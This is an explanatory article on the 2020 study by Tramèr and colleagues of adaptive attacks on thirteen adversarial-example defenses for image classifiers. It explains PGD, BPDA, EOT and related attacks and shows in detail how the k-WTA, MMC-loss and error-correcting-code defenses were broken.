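# The 2020 adaptive breaks of thirteen published adversarial example defenses

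## What did the 2020 study set out to test, and how?

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker alters the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried to build defenses, meaning models that resist such inputs or components that detect them. Most failed soon after publication, when someone tried a stronger attack.

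In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, four researchers, Florian Tramèr of Stanford, Nicholas Carlini of Google, Wieland Brendel of the University of Tübingen and Aleksander Mądry of MIT, attacked thirteen recent defenses from leading machine learning conferences and reduced the robustness of each below what its authors had reported. They released the paper in February 2020 and published it at NeurIPS 2020, one of the three conferences from which they had drawn the defenses. Researchers had broken groups of defenses before, but most of these thirteen had already passed their own authors' version of the kind of test meant to expose a bad defense.

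### What counts as small, and what counts as robust

An image classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ numbers called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the model's answer is the class with the largest logit. If $x$ is a clean input, $y$ is its correct label and $f(x)$ is the model's answer, an adversarial example is an input $x'$ close to $x$ for which $f(x') \neq y$. In a targeted attack, the attacker also picks a wrong class $t$ and needs $f(x') = t$, which is harder.

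Researchers mostly use three distances to measure how close an adversarial example is to the original image. The $\ell_0$ distance counts how many pixels differ, the $\ell_2$ distance is Euclidean distance, and the $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation bound $\epsilon$ is the most the attacker may change under the chosen distance. The most common setting in the 2020 study is an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255, or about 0.031, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each of them by at most 8 levels. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes, also recur. An undefended model can fail well inside such bounds. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) fooled an ImageNet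 classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

Real attackers have no reason to respect an $\ell_p$ bound. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this and call this kind of restriction highly limited. They argue for keeping it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

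All thirteen defenses were presented as robust to white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the whole defense procedure. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everybody knows how it works. A defense may still draw fresh random numbers that the attacker can't see each time it runs, as long as the attacker knows their distribution.

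Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, and the measured figure depends on the attack used. The true figure is the accuracy against the best possible attack, which for neural networks usually takes too much computation to find exactly. Testing with a real attack gives an upper bound. If a model keeps 50% accuracy against some attack, its true robust accuracy is 50% or less, possibly much less. A weak attack therefore makes a defense look more robust than it is. Defenders also have a harder case to make than attackers, because they must give convincing evidence that no attack succeeds, and a single successful attack refutes their claim.

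Some defenses add a detector, a component that rejects inputs that appear adversarial. Its designers set the threshold to give a fixed false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs it wrongly rejects. An attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector with the same image.

The defense with the best record when the study appeared was adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples that an attack generates during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

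$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation within the bound that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In 2017 this method gave 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks tried. Those figures are now out of date, but adversarial training serves here as a baseline. Several of the thirteen defenses have a version that adds it, and the question for those is whether the combination does any better than adversarial training alone.

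### The attacker's standard tools

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas most attacks keep the weights fixed and adjust an image to raise the loss. The quantity the attacker optimises is called the attack loss. The usual first choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss to work out whether to raise or lower each pixel value and how strongly a small change would affect the loss.

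Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats small steps along that gradient. For an $\ell_\infty$ bound the update is

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

where $B$ is the set of all images within $\epsilon$ of the original, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ moves anything that has left $B$ back to the nearest point inside it. Take a pixel value of 100, a bound of 8 and a step size of 2. If the gradient stays positive and the search begins at the original image, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would make it 110, and the projection returns it to 108. In practice the attack begins at a random point in $B$, and a careful evaluator runs it several times from different starting points and counts a success if any run succeeds.

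Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. However, they tested only ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and a defense that reshapes the loss surface may not produce the same clustering.

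The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model predict a target class, rather than fixing a bound on the perturbation's size. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant $c$ times a margin, the amount by which the largest other logit exceeds the target class's logit. It finds a good $c$ by binary search. Carlini and Wagner computed the margin from logits because the gradients of the probabilities vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single value of $c$ suits the whole search.

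*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a technique for attacking defenses with a component that yields no useful gradient, such as a step that rounds pixel values. The attacker runs the component normally on the forward pass, then replaces it with a similar smooth function when computing gradients on the backward pass. If the component only cleans up the image, so that its output stays close to its input, the substitute can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

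Expectation over transformation (EOT) is for defenses that make random choices. The attacker samples the defense's randomness $n$ times, averages the $n$ gradients and steps along the average:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{\nabla_x L_{1}(x,y) + \nabla_x L_{2}(x,y) + \cdots + \nabla_x L_{n}(x,y)}{n}$$

where $L_k$ is the attack loss under the $k$-th random draw. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had devised the method for a different purpose, to make adversarial examples that survive changes of angle and viewpoint.

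Black-box attacks use only the model's outputs. A score-based attack uses the scores for each class. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), for example, estimates gradients from the scores returned by repeated queries. A decision-based attack uses only the final label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and follows the border of the misclassified region towards the clean image. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts the example on a substitute model and hopes that it also works on the real one. A white-box attacker can also use any of these attacks, and may have good reason to when a defense has made the gradients useless.

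A multi-targeted attack targets each wrong class in turn and keeps the best result. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gave each wrong class $t$ its own loss, $z_t - z_y$, where $z$ stands for the logits and $y$ is the correct class. An untargeted attack tends to move toward whichever wrong class seems easiest to reach at the start, which may not lead to an adversarial example. On CIFAR-10 the method runs nine attacks per image, although using fewer restarts for each class can offset much of the added computation.

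The last tool is the feature-matching attack, which Sabour and colleagues published in 2016. The attacker picks a clean image from another class and perturbs $x$ until the values at a chosen layer of the network match those the clean image produces. This is useful against detectors, because any statistic a detector computes from the matched values will look like that of a clean image.

### When the attack fails and the defense is still weak

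It is easy to run a dozen attacks from a toolbox like this, see them all fail and wrongly conclude that a model is robust. This mistake happens in two standard ways.

One is gradient masking: the defense makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues described three ways in which the design of a defense can cause it. A non-differentiable or numerically unstable step can leave the gradient missing or incorrect. Randomness can make any single gradient unrepresentative. And a very long chain of computation can make the gradient explode or shrink to nothing. They also listed symptoms, and these come up again and again in the 2020 study:

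- an attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed
- accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit
- raising the bound does not raise the attacker's success rate

None of these should happen if the gradient attack is working. A large enough change can turn any picture into a different one, so occasional failures with no limit on the size of the change point to a fault in the attack.

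The other failure is an inconsistent attack loss, one where a better value does not always mean a stronger attack. Suppose an attacker has to fool a classifier and also get past a detector, and adds together a loss for each goal. The total can keep improving as the classifier grows more confident in the wrong answer, even though the detector still rejects the image. More steps and restarts will not help, because even an image with the best possible loss might fail. Tramèr and colleagues regard this as a deeper problem than a loss that is hard to optimise, and they found it in many of the evaluations they examined.

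### The rounds before 2020

Defensive distillation was an early case. Its designers had reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner used the attacks described above to reach a 100% success rate on the same kind of distilled network.

A year later, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from seven papers and got past all of them. Against an attacker who targeted the specific method, five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Detection could depend heavily on what the attacker knew. Grosse and colleagues, for example, had trained a network on MNIST with an extra class for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of the attacks that Carlini and Wagner had aimed at the undefended network. When they aimed the same attack at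 the defended network, it succeeded every time, and the average $\ell_2$ change it needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

An adaptive attack is designed against one particular defense, with full knowledge of how that defense works. Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious choice of attack loss often made a detector look much stronger than it was, so knowing how a defense worked was not enough to test it well.

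In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defenses at that year's ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Using techniques that included BPDA and EOT, they circumvented six of the seven completely and one partially. The other two defenses, both forms of adversarial training, held up.

One of the broken defenses, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. The original paper combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.031, measured with its own attack. The new attack reduced accuracy to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training kept without the encoding. This is probably because the network had trained against the weaker attack and had learned to resist only that one.

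Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses whose authors tried an adaptive attack rose from near zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. They give no count for the last figure, so it is best to treat it as an informed impression. The increase is still hard to doubt, and it leads to the question that the 2020 paper sets out to answer: "With their much-improved evaluation practices, are these defenses truly robust?"

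The authors suspected that evaluations were still going wrong because papers often took an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defense and ran it on the new one with little thought about what to change. They put part of the blame on papers like their own earlier ones, which had presented the final, successful attack without the failed attempts or the process that led to it. A reader could copy the attack but learn very little about designing the next one. The 2020 paper is therefore also meant to teach, and its authors call it a tutorial. They also say that they needed no new techniques. If that is right, the researchers who proposed the defenses could have found the same weaknesses with published tools, and the problem was their method.

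### Which thirteen, and why

Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses by two criteria. The paper had to have been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, which meant that independent reviewers had found it interesting and sound. The defense also had to clearly illustrate a distinct idea, so when two defenses relied on the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, the study included only one. The thirteen defenses cover a wide range of approaches, but because they were hand-picked, the fact that all thirteen were broken can't be used to estimate how many published defenses would fail.

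The authors picked the defenses by hand, but they state that the paper includes their evaluation of every defense they initially selected, not just the ones they broke. They acknowledge that some of the defenses turned out to fail in similar ways, and they kept those in.

The reasons they give for individual choices are a little less tidy than the selection rule. Three of the thirteen defenses combine several models, and they included one of these because another had proved weak and they wanted to see whether this one would do better. That suggests they made at least one choice after seeing a result, so they probably didn't choose all thirteen at once. This doesn't affect their promise to report everything.

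The thirteen, arranged by the kind of idea behind them, are these:

- *k-Winners Take All*, by Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, ICLR 2020. Each layer of the network keeps its largest values and sets the rest to zero, with the declared purpose of spoiling the gradient.
- *Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy*, by Pang, Xu and colleagues, ICLR 2020. A new training loss pulls the features of each image towards a fixed centre for its class.
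- *Ensemble Diversity*, by Pang, Xu and colleagues, ICML 2019. Several models train together, with a term that rewards them for differing over the wrong classes.
- *Error Correcting Codes*, by Verma and Swami, NeurIPS 2019. Each of many small classifiers supplies one bit of a codeword, and the class with the closest codeword wins.
- *EMPIR*, by Sen, Ravindran and Raghunathan, ICLR 2020. Models that store their numbers at different levels of precision take a majority vote.
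- *Robust Sparse Fourier Transform*, by Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, NeurIPS 2018. The defense compresses each image to its strongest frequency components, as protection against attacks that change only a few pixels.
- *ME-Net*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2019. The defense throws away random pixels and reconstructs the image from the remainder.
- *Mixup Inference*, by Pang, Xu and Zhu, ICLR 2020. The defense blends the input with randomly drawn images and averages the logits.
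- *The Odds are Odd*, by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, ICML 2019. A detector adds noise to the input and rejects it if the logits shift too much.
- *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, by Hu, Yu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2019. A detector checks how the input responds to noise and how many steps an attack needs to change its label.
- *Temporal Dependency*, by Yang, Li and colleagues, ICLR 2019. A detector for speech recognition compares the transcript of the first part of a recording with the start of the full transcript.
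- *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust?*, by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, ICML 2019. A model of how the data arise scores the input separately under each class.
- *Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, by Yin, Kolouri and Rohde, ICLR 2020. Every class has its own adversarially trained detector.

*Temporal Dependency* is the only one of the thirteen defenses that deals with sound. The study's authors included it partly because it was the only defense they had seen at these conferences that was not about image classification.

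### From first reading to final attack

All thirteen evaluations follow the same structure. Tramèr and colleagues first explain how the defense works, suggest that the reader try to think of an attack before reading on, and say why they chose that defense. They then present their hypotheses. They formed these by reading the paper for signs that the original tests had missed something and by studying the source code, which they could get for every defense, either publicly or on request. Next they describe their early experiments, including some that failed, and then the final attack, which they usually built by writing a better loss, choosing a way to optimise it, and repeating the process based on the results. Each evaluation ends with lessons and a few exercises. They say that they present the steps in the order they took them, without using hindsight to show how they might have found the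 flaw sooner.

The 2020 study tested each defense under the type of distance for which its authors had claimed robustness. This matters for fairness, because a model's failure against changes it was never meant to resist would not refute its authors' claims. The attacks were untargeted, as is normal in evaluations by defense designers, except in the case of the speech defense. An untargeted attack on that defense would mostly produce misspellings, so the study used an attack that made the system output a chosen phrase.

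The study tested whether each defense's original evaluation was adequate. This required finding an attack that did clearly better than those in the original paper, but not necessarily one that reduced accuracy to zero. If a paper claims 50% robust accuracy and a new attack under the same perturbation limit leaves 30%, the claim is wrong. Like every final accuracy figure in the study, the 30% is only an upper bound on the defense's robust accuracy.

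The authors did not want to declare the underlying ideas worthless either. They write that some version of these techniques may well make models more robust, but that anyone who claims this has to support it with a strong adaptive evaluation.

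## Why did scrambled gradients and a new training loss give no protection?

Two of the thirteen defenses, both first published online in 2019, used a single network and did not modify the input. One replaced the network's activation function, and the other replaced its training loss. Standard gradient attacks failed against both, and their designers took this as a sign of robustness.

### A network built to break the gradient

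A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, and an activation function modifies the output of each layer before the next one receives it. The usual choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest alone. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed a function that keeps the $k$ largest values in the whole layer and sets all others to zero:

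$$\phi_k(v)_j = \begin{cases} v_j & \text{if } v_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } v \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the list of values the layer outputs. Layers differ in size, so the designers fix a sparsity ratio $\gamma$ and set $k$ to that fraction of the layer's values. They got their best results with $\gamma = 0.1$, which keeps one value in ten.

Take a layer with four outputs and $k = 1$, and suppose that the next layer multiplies them by the weights 0, 3, 0 and −3 and adds up the results. A tiny change in the image moves two of the four values by 0.01:

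| | Layer output | After k-WTA | Next value, k-WTA | Next value, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40, 2.00, 1.10, 1.99 | 0, 2.00, 0, 0 | 6.00 | 0.03 |
| After | 0.40, 1.99, 1.10, 2.00 | 0, 0, 0, 2.00 | −6.00 | −0.03 |

The next value barely changes with ReLU, but it drops by 12 with k-WTA because the surviving unit switches from the second to the fourth. Based on the gradient computed before the switch, lowering the second unit by 0.01 should lower the result by only 0.03. That gradient is zero for the fourth unit, so it doesn't reflect the effect of the switch.

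The designers wanted a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated". They knew that Athalye and colleagues had broken earlier defenses that hid the gradient, but argued that their defense differed because it destroyed the gradient at the jumps, where it is undefined. They knew of no smooth substitute for k-WTA that BPDA could use. Even if an attacker found one, it would have to be used at every layer, and the designers expected the errors to build up until the estimated gradient was useless.

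They also proved two theorems about layers with random weights. If the layer is wide enough, even a very small change in the direction of the input almost certainly changes which units survive. If it is wider still, different training images activate separate sets of units, which helps explain why the jumps don't spoil training. The theory concerns how hard it is to find an adversarial example by following gradients. It doesn't show that an image has no adversarial example nearby, which is the main question for the defense's security.

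Tramèr and colleagues picked this defense because it took gradient masking to an extreme. If it had held up, the common view that masking is a basic flaw would have been wrong.

### Why the original tests missed the problem

Xiao and colleagues tested a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.031. With ordinary training, accuracy under their strongest attack was 0% for the ReLU version and 13.1% for the k-WTA version. With adversarial training, the figures were 43.6% and 50.7% (the 2020 study quotes the last figure as 50.0%). Switching from ReLU to k-WTA modestly lowered accuracy on clean images, from 92.9% to 89.3% with ordinary training and from 83.5% to 78.9% with adversarial training.

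Their attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, the cross-entropy loss fluctuated without reliably improving on average. The attack found some adversarial examples, but apparently by luck.

They then plotted the gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest one while moving an image along a random direction. The gap stayed roughly constant between sudden jumps, all within a 0.1% change to the input. A k-WTA network is a linear function of its input as long as the same units stay active in every layer, and it switches to another linear function when the set of active units changes. Unlike the linear pieces of a ReLU network, these pieces don't meet at their edges. The gradient correctly describes the slope of the current piece, but most of the change in the loss comes from the jumps between pieces.

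Xiao and colleagues had seen this too. They published plots showing a very jagged loss surface and offered this as the explanation for the network's robustness. But a jagged loss surface can also be a symptom of gradient masking, which is a reason to try an attack that doesn't depend on the local gradient.

They did look for one of those symptoms, a black-box attack that beats the white-box ones, but reported not finding it. However, the only black-box attacks they ran were transfer attacks. In the version they called strongest, they trained a second copy of the network from a different random start, crafted adversarial examples on one copy and tried them on the other. Tramèr and colleagues object that two such copies can differ a lot internally even with the same architecture, and that transfer attacks therefore often need much larger perturbations than direct ones. *Beware the Black-Box*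 (2020), a later study of black-box attacks on recent defenses, also calls this test weak.

Xiao and colleagues' own results show how little the transfer test could reveal here. Attacks transferred between two ordinary ReLU copies left 4.8% accuracy, while attacks transferred between two k-WTA copies left 71.2%. Attacks crafted on an ordinary ReLU network reduced the k-WTA network's accuracy further, to 61.2%, so the supposedly strongest transfer attack was not the strongest in their table. A likely reason is that many examples crafted on a k-WTA network exploit jumps peculiar to that copy. Whatever the reason, the k-WTA network failed far more often under direct attack, so its high accuracy under transfer attacks was not evidence that it was robust.

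### Measuring the slope over a wider area

Because each plateau is tiny, an attacker can ignore the slope at a single point and estimate the trend across many plateaus. To do this, Tramèr and colleagues drew 20,000 random perturbations around the current image at every step. The noise had a standard deviation of 8/255, about thirty times the range of their plot. They took 100 steps, for a total of two million evaluations of the network per image. Accuracy at 8/255 fell from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

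The second result is more damaging because the ReLU version kept 43.6% accuracy after the same adversarial training, so the new activation function seems to have removed most of the protection that this training normally gives. Thermometer encoding had also weakened adversarial training. The k-WTA network had trained against PGD with only eight steps.

The study is inconsistent about how it used those 20,000 samples. The text proposes a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from finite differences, meaning that it compares the loss at pairs of nearby points. The printed formula instead averages true gradients, which only a white-box attacker can compute:

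$$g(x) = \frac{2}{\sigma M}\sum_{j=0}^{M/2}\Big[\nabla_x L(x+\delta_j, y) + \nabla_x L(x-\delta_j, y)\Big]$$

Here $M$ is 20,000, $\delta_j$ is a random perturbation and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. A usual finite-difference estimate would be

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\delta_j\Big[L(x+\delta_j, y) - L(x-\delta_j, y)\Big]$$

The two estimates point in roughly the same direction when the loss is smooth, but they can differ completely when it has jumps. On a staircase whose steps are 0.001 wide and 0.001 high, the slope is zero everywhere except at the edges, so the average of 20,000 slopes is also zero. Comparing the heights of two points 0.06 apart gives the correct overall slope of 1. The pieces of a k-WTA network are not perfectly flat, so averaging gradients might still work to some extent, but it leaves out the jumps.

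Later readers have interpreted the attack as both white-box and black-box. *Beware the Black-Box* describes it as a white-box attack with a special averaging technique, and adds that Tramèr and colleagues suggested a black-box attack without testing one. The SecML-Torch software library's tutorial *Defeating Noisy Gradients* implements it with finite differences and no white-box gradient. The finite-difference reading seems more likely, since the study's hypothesis, lessons and exercises all refer to a black-box attack, and the division by $\sigma$ has no purpose in a plain average of gradients. The difference matters to someone repeating the attack from the formula, but it doesn't affect the accuracy figures, because anyone can check whether an image fools the network without knowing how the attacker found it.

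The tutorial also gives a rough idea of the effect of a simpler mistake, returning the attack's last step instead of its best one. On five test images, accuracy under ordinary PGD was 100% when the attack returned its last step and 60% when it returned the best step it had found. Averaging finite differences over 300 samples lowered accuracy further, to 20%. Five images are far too few to estimate a success rate, but it makes sense that the last step is often not the best one on a surface this jagged.

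Tramèr and colleagues did not need the smooth substitute that Xiao and colleagues doubted could exist, and left finding one as an exercise for the reader.

### Pulling each class towards a fixed centre

The second defense has no deliberate jumps, and its gradients failed for a different reason. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) started from earlier evidence that robust classifiers need more training data than ordinary ones. They hoped to get a similar benefit from existing data by packing the images of each class closely together in feature space, the space of values the network computes just before it chooses a class. Cross-entropy depends only on the logits' relative values, which they argued lets the features spread out.

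Their replacement, the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss, penalises the squared distance between an image's features $g(x)$ and a fixed centre $\mu_y$ for its class:

$$L_{\text{MMC}}(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|g(x)-\mu_y\|_2^2$$

The designers choose the centres before training, give each a length of 10, and spread them as far apart in angle as possible. The network then assigns an image to the class with the nearest centre:

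$$f(x) = \arg\min_{i}\|g(x)-\mu_i\|_2$$

On CIFAR-10 the method kept 92.7% accuracy on clean images, almost the same as ordinary training. Under 50 steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255, its accuracy was 24.8%, compared with 3.6% for ordinary training. That is well below what adversarial training achieves, but the method needed almost no extra computation.

### Why the logits starved the attack

To obtain class probabilities, the defense uses the negative distances to the centres as logits and applies softmax. Tramèr and colleagues looked at these logits and found that the largest was usually near 0 and the others near −200. The geometry accounts for this. With ten centres of length 10 spread evenly, the squared distance between any two is about 222, so an image whose features sit exactly on the right centre has one logit of 0 and nine of about −222. (The study prints both the loss and the logits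 without the square, but unsquared distances would give logits of only about −15.)

Logits this far apart are a problem for an attacker who uses cross-entropy. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to logit $z_i$ is $p_i - 1$ for the correct class and $p_i$ for every other class, where $p_i$ is the softmax probability. For ten classes with nine equal wrong logits, the numbers are:

| Correct logit | Each wrong logit | Gradient at correct logit | Gradient at each wrong logit |
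|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −0.057 | 0.0064 |
| 0 | −200 | −1.2 × 10⁻⁸⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| 0 | −2 | −0.55 | 0.061 |

The first row could come from an ordinary classifier, and the second is typical of the MMC network. Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores both gradients in the second row as exactly zero. Each pixel's gradient is a weighted sum of these numbers, so it is also zero, and PGD leaves the image unchanged. A random starting point helps only if it already brings the gap between the logits down to about 100.

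The third row shows the same logits divided by 100. Dividing them keeps their order, so the network gives the same answers, but the gradient is large. Carlini and Wagner had broken defensive distillation with this trick, and Tramèr and colleagues tried it here. It lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. They found even this small drop worrying, because rescaling the logits doesn't change the classifier's answers and shouldn't make it easier to attack. The defense based on error-correcting codes had a related numerical fault.

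### Aiming at the centres

Since the network simply picks the nearest centre, an attacker can drop softmax and cross-entropy and move the features directly towards a wrong centre. Tramèr and colleagues ran a multi-targeted attack that minimised, for each wrong class $i$,

$$L(x) = \|g(x)-\mu_i\|_2^2$$

This reduced accuracy to below 0.5% at 0.031.

Geometry suggests one reason, not discussed in the study, why this works better than rescaled cross-entropy. When the features sit on the correct centre, the nine wrong centres are equally close, so the untargeted gradient points directly away from the correct centre rather than towards any particular wrong one. The features would have to travel 10 units in that direction before a wrong centre became nearest. If they head for one wrong centre, they need to travel only about 7.5 units, half the distance between two centres. This calculation is only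 a rough guide, because a real network won't turn changes in pixels into changes in features this neatly.

The study wrongly describes the original paper as having no analysis of adaptive attacks. Pang and colleagues devote a section and an appendix to them, and they label the MMC results in their main table as coming from adaptive attacks. One of their attack objectives maximises the distance to the correct centre, and another minimises the distance to a chosen wrong centre. The second is the same as the study's final loss apart from a factor of one half. The instructions for their code, *Max Mahalanobis Training*, also include a setting that users must change for an adaptive attack.

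With the targeted objective and 50 steps, Pang and colleagues still measured 26.6% accuracy. The clearest difference is that their objective takes a single target label, whereas Tramèr and colleagues tried every wrong class. The study doesn't report the number of steps or restarts for this attack, so it's hard to tell how much of the drop came from the extra targets. If anything, the correction makes this a better example of the study's main complaint, because the designers had a suitable loss and still stopped too early.

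They had also checked for gradient masking with SPSA, a black-box method that estimates the gradient from random probes. As they raised the number of probes from 128 to 8,192, accuracy fell from 57% to 37%, close to the 36% under ten steps of untargeted PGD. They took this agreement as evidence that the robustness was real. But it only shows that the two methods were about equally effective at the same goal, and neither was used to target all nine wrong classes.

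Pang and colleagues also combined the MMC loss with adversarial training, and Tramèr and colleagues report no attack on this version. Its reported accuracy was 53.5% to 55.0% under 50 steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255, compared with 47.8% to 53.9% for adversarial training with cross-entropy. The failure of the plain version is a good reason to doubt these gains, particularly the smaller one of about one percentage point, but it doesn't refute them.

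## Why did combining several models not stop the attacks?

An ensemble is a group of models that vote on an answer or average their outputs. Ensembles are attractive as defenses because an adversarial example made for one network does not always work on another, and an attacker has to fool enough of the members to change the result. Three of the thirteen defenses are ensembles, and each is designed to make its members differ so that they won't all make the same mistake.

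A white-box attacker can treat the whole ensemble as one function of the image, compute its gradient through all the members at once, and search for a change that fools them together, so the attack doesn't need an example that transfers from one member to the next. Most earlier ensemble defenses had failed, and Tramèr and colleagues chose the three in their study because they looked like the strongest of their kind.

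### Codewords instead of classes

A classifier for ten classes normally has ten outputs, and training pushes the correct one towards 1 and the rest towards 0. In their 2019 paper *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, Verma and Swami instead give each class a string of bits, called a codeword, and train the model to output the correct codeword. Engineers use such codes to send data over noisy lines. If the codewords differ from each other in enough places, the receiver can work out the message even when a few bits arrive wrong.

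Take four classes with five-bit codewords, any two of which differ in at least three places. An attacker starts with a picture of a dog, for which the model correctly outputs 11100:

| Class | Codeword | Bits that differ from 11101 | Bits that differ from 11111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 00000 | 4 | 5 |
| Dog | 11100 | 1 | 2 |
| Ship | 00111 | 3 | 2 |
| Truck | 11011 | 2 | 1 |

If the attacker flips only the last bit, the output becomes 11101, which is still nearest to the codeword for dog. Flipping the fourth bit as well gives 11111, which is nearest to the codeword for truck.

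Verma and Swami used Hadamard codes, in which any two codewords differ in exactly half their bits, so 32-bit codewords differ in 16 places. With the usual one output per class, they differ in only two. The best versions of the defense write the bits as −1 and +1 and squeeze each raw output into that range with tanh, an S-shaped function. The probability of class $k$ then depends on how well the squeezed outputs $s$ correlate with its codeword $C_k$:

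$$p(k) = \frac{\max(s \cdot C_k,\, 0)}{\sum_i \max(s \cdot C_i,\, 0)}$$

Tramèr and colleagues describe the last step differently, as a choice based on the distance between the outputs and each codeword, and they print it with an arg max. Taken literally, that picks the codeword furthest away. For codewords of $N$ bits written as −1 and +1,

$$\|s - C_k\|_2^2 = \|s\|_2^2 + N - 2\, s \cdot C_k$$

so the highest correlation goes with the smallest distance, and the formula needs an arg min. This looks like a misprint, since one of their own exercises refers to the closest codeword.

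A long code gives little protection if one small change to the image flips many bits together. Verma and Swami therefore split the work among four networks that share no weights, each of which outputs a quarter of the bits. (Tramèr and colleagues describe the defense as having one classifier per bit.) Each bit also divides the classes into two groups in its own way, so the networks learn different tasks, which the designers expected to make their errors less alike.

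They supported this with an argument about distances. A small change $\delta x$ to the image changes the raw outputs by roughly $J \cdot \delta x$, where $J$ is the matrix of slopes. Codewords that are far apart require a larger change in the outputs. Since they found slopes of similar size with and without the codes, the attacker should need a larger change to the image. The reasoning is fair, but it doesn't establish that the attacker needs more than the 8 levels per colour value that the usual bound allows.

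On CIFAR-10, Verma and Swami reported 57.4% accuracy for their 32-bit ensemble under PGD at a bound of 0.031, compared with 47.0% for the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues. The ensemble used no adversarial training and had 2.6 million weights, compared with 45.9 million in the other model. A 64-bit version reached 60.1%. The meta-review NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper called the results "very promising".

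### What a grey image gives away

Verma and Swami also plotted accuracy against the size of the bound. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the defense still had nearly 40% accuracy at a bound of 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. At that bound, an attacker can turn any picture into the same grey square by setting every pixel to 0.5. The classifier has to give all those squares the same label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy can be at most about 10%. An attack that leaves 40% accuracy has therefore missed adversarial examples that anybody could construct by hand.

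Verma and Swami themselves attribute the sharp drop in accuracy around 0.5 to the grey image. They then cite the further fall to nearly zero at larger bounds as "crucial evidence" against gradient masking. But accuracy should already have fallen to the level of guessing by 0.5. The 40% figure must come from their MNIST plot, since the CIFAR-10 plot ends at about 0.3. Each curve is based on only 200 test images, but that is enough to distinguish 40% from the 10% expected from guessing.

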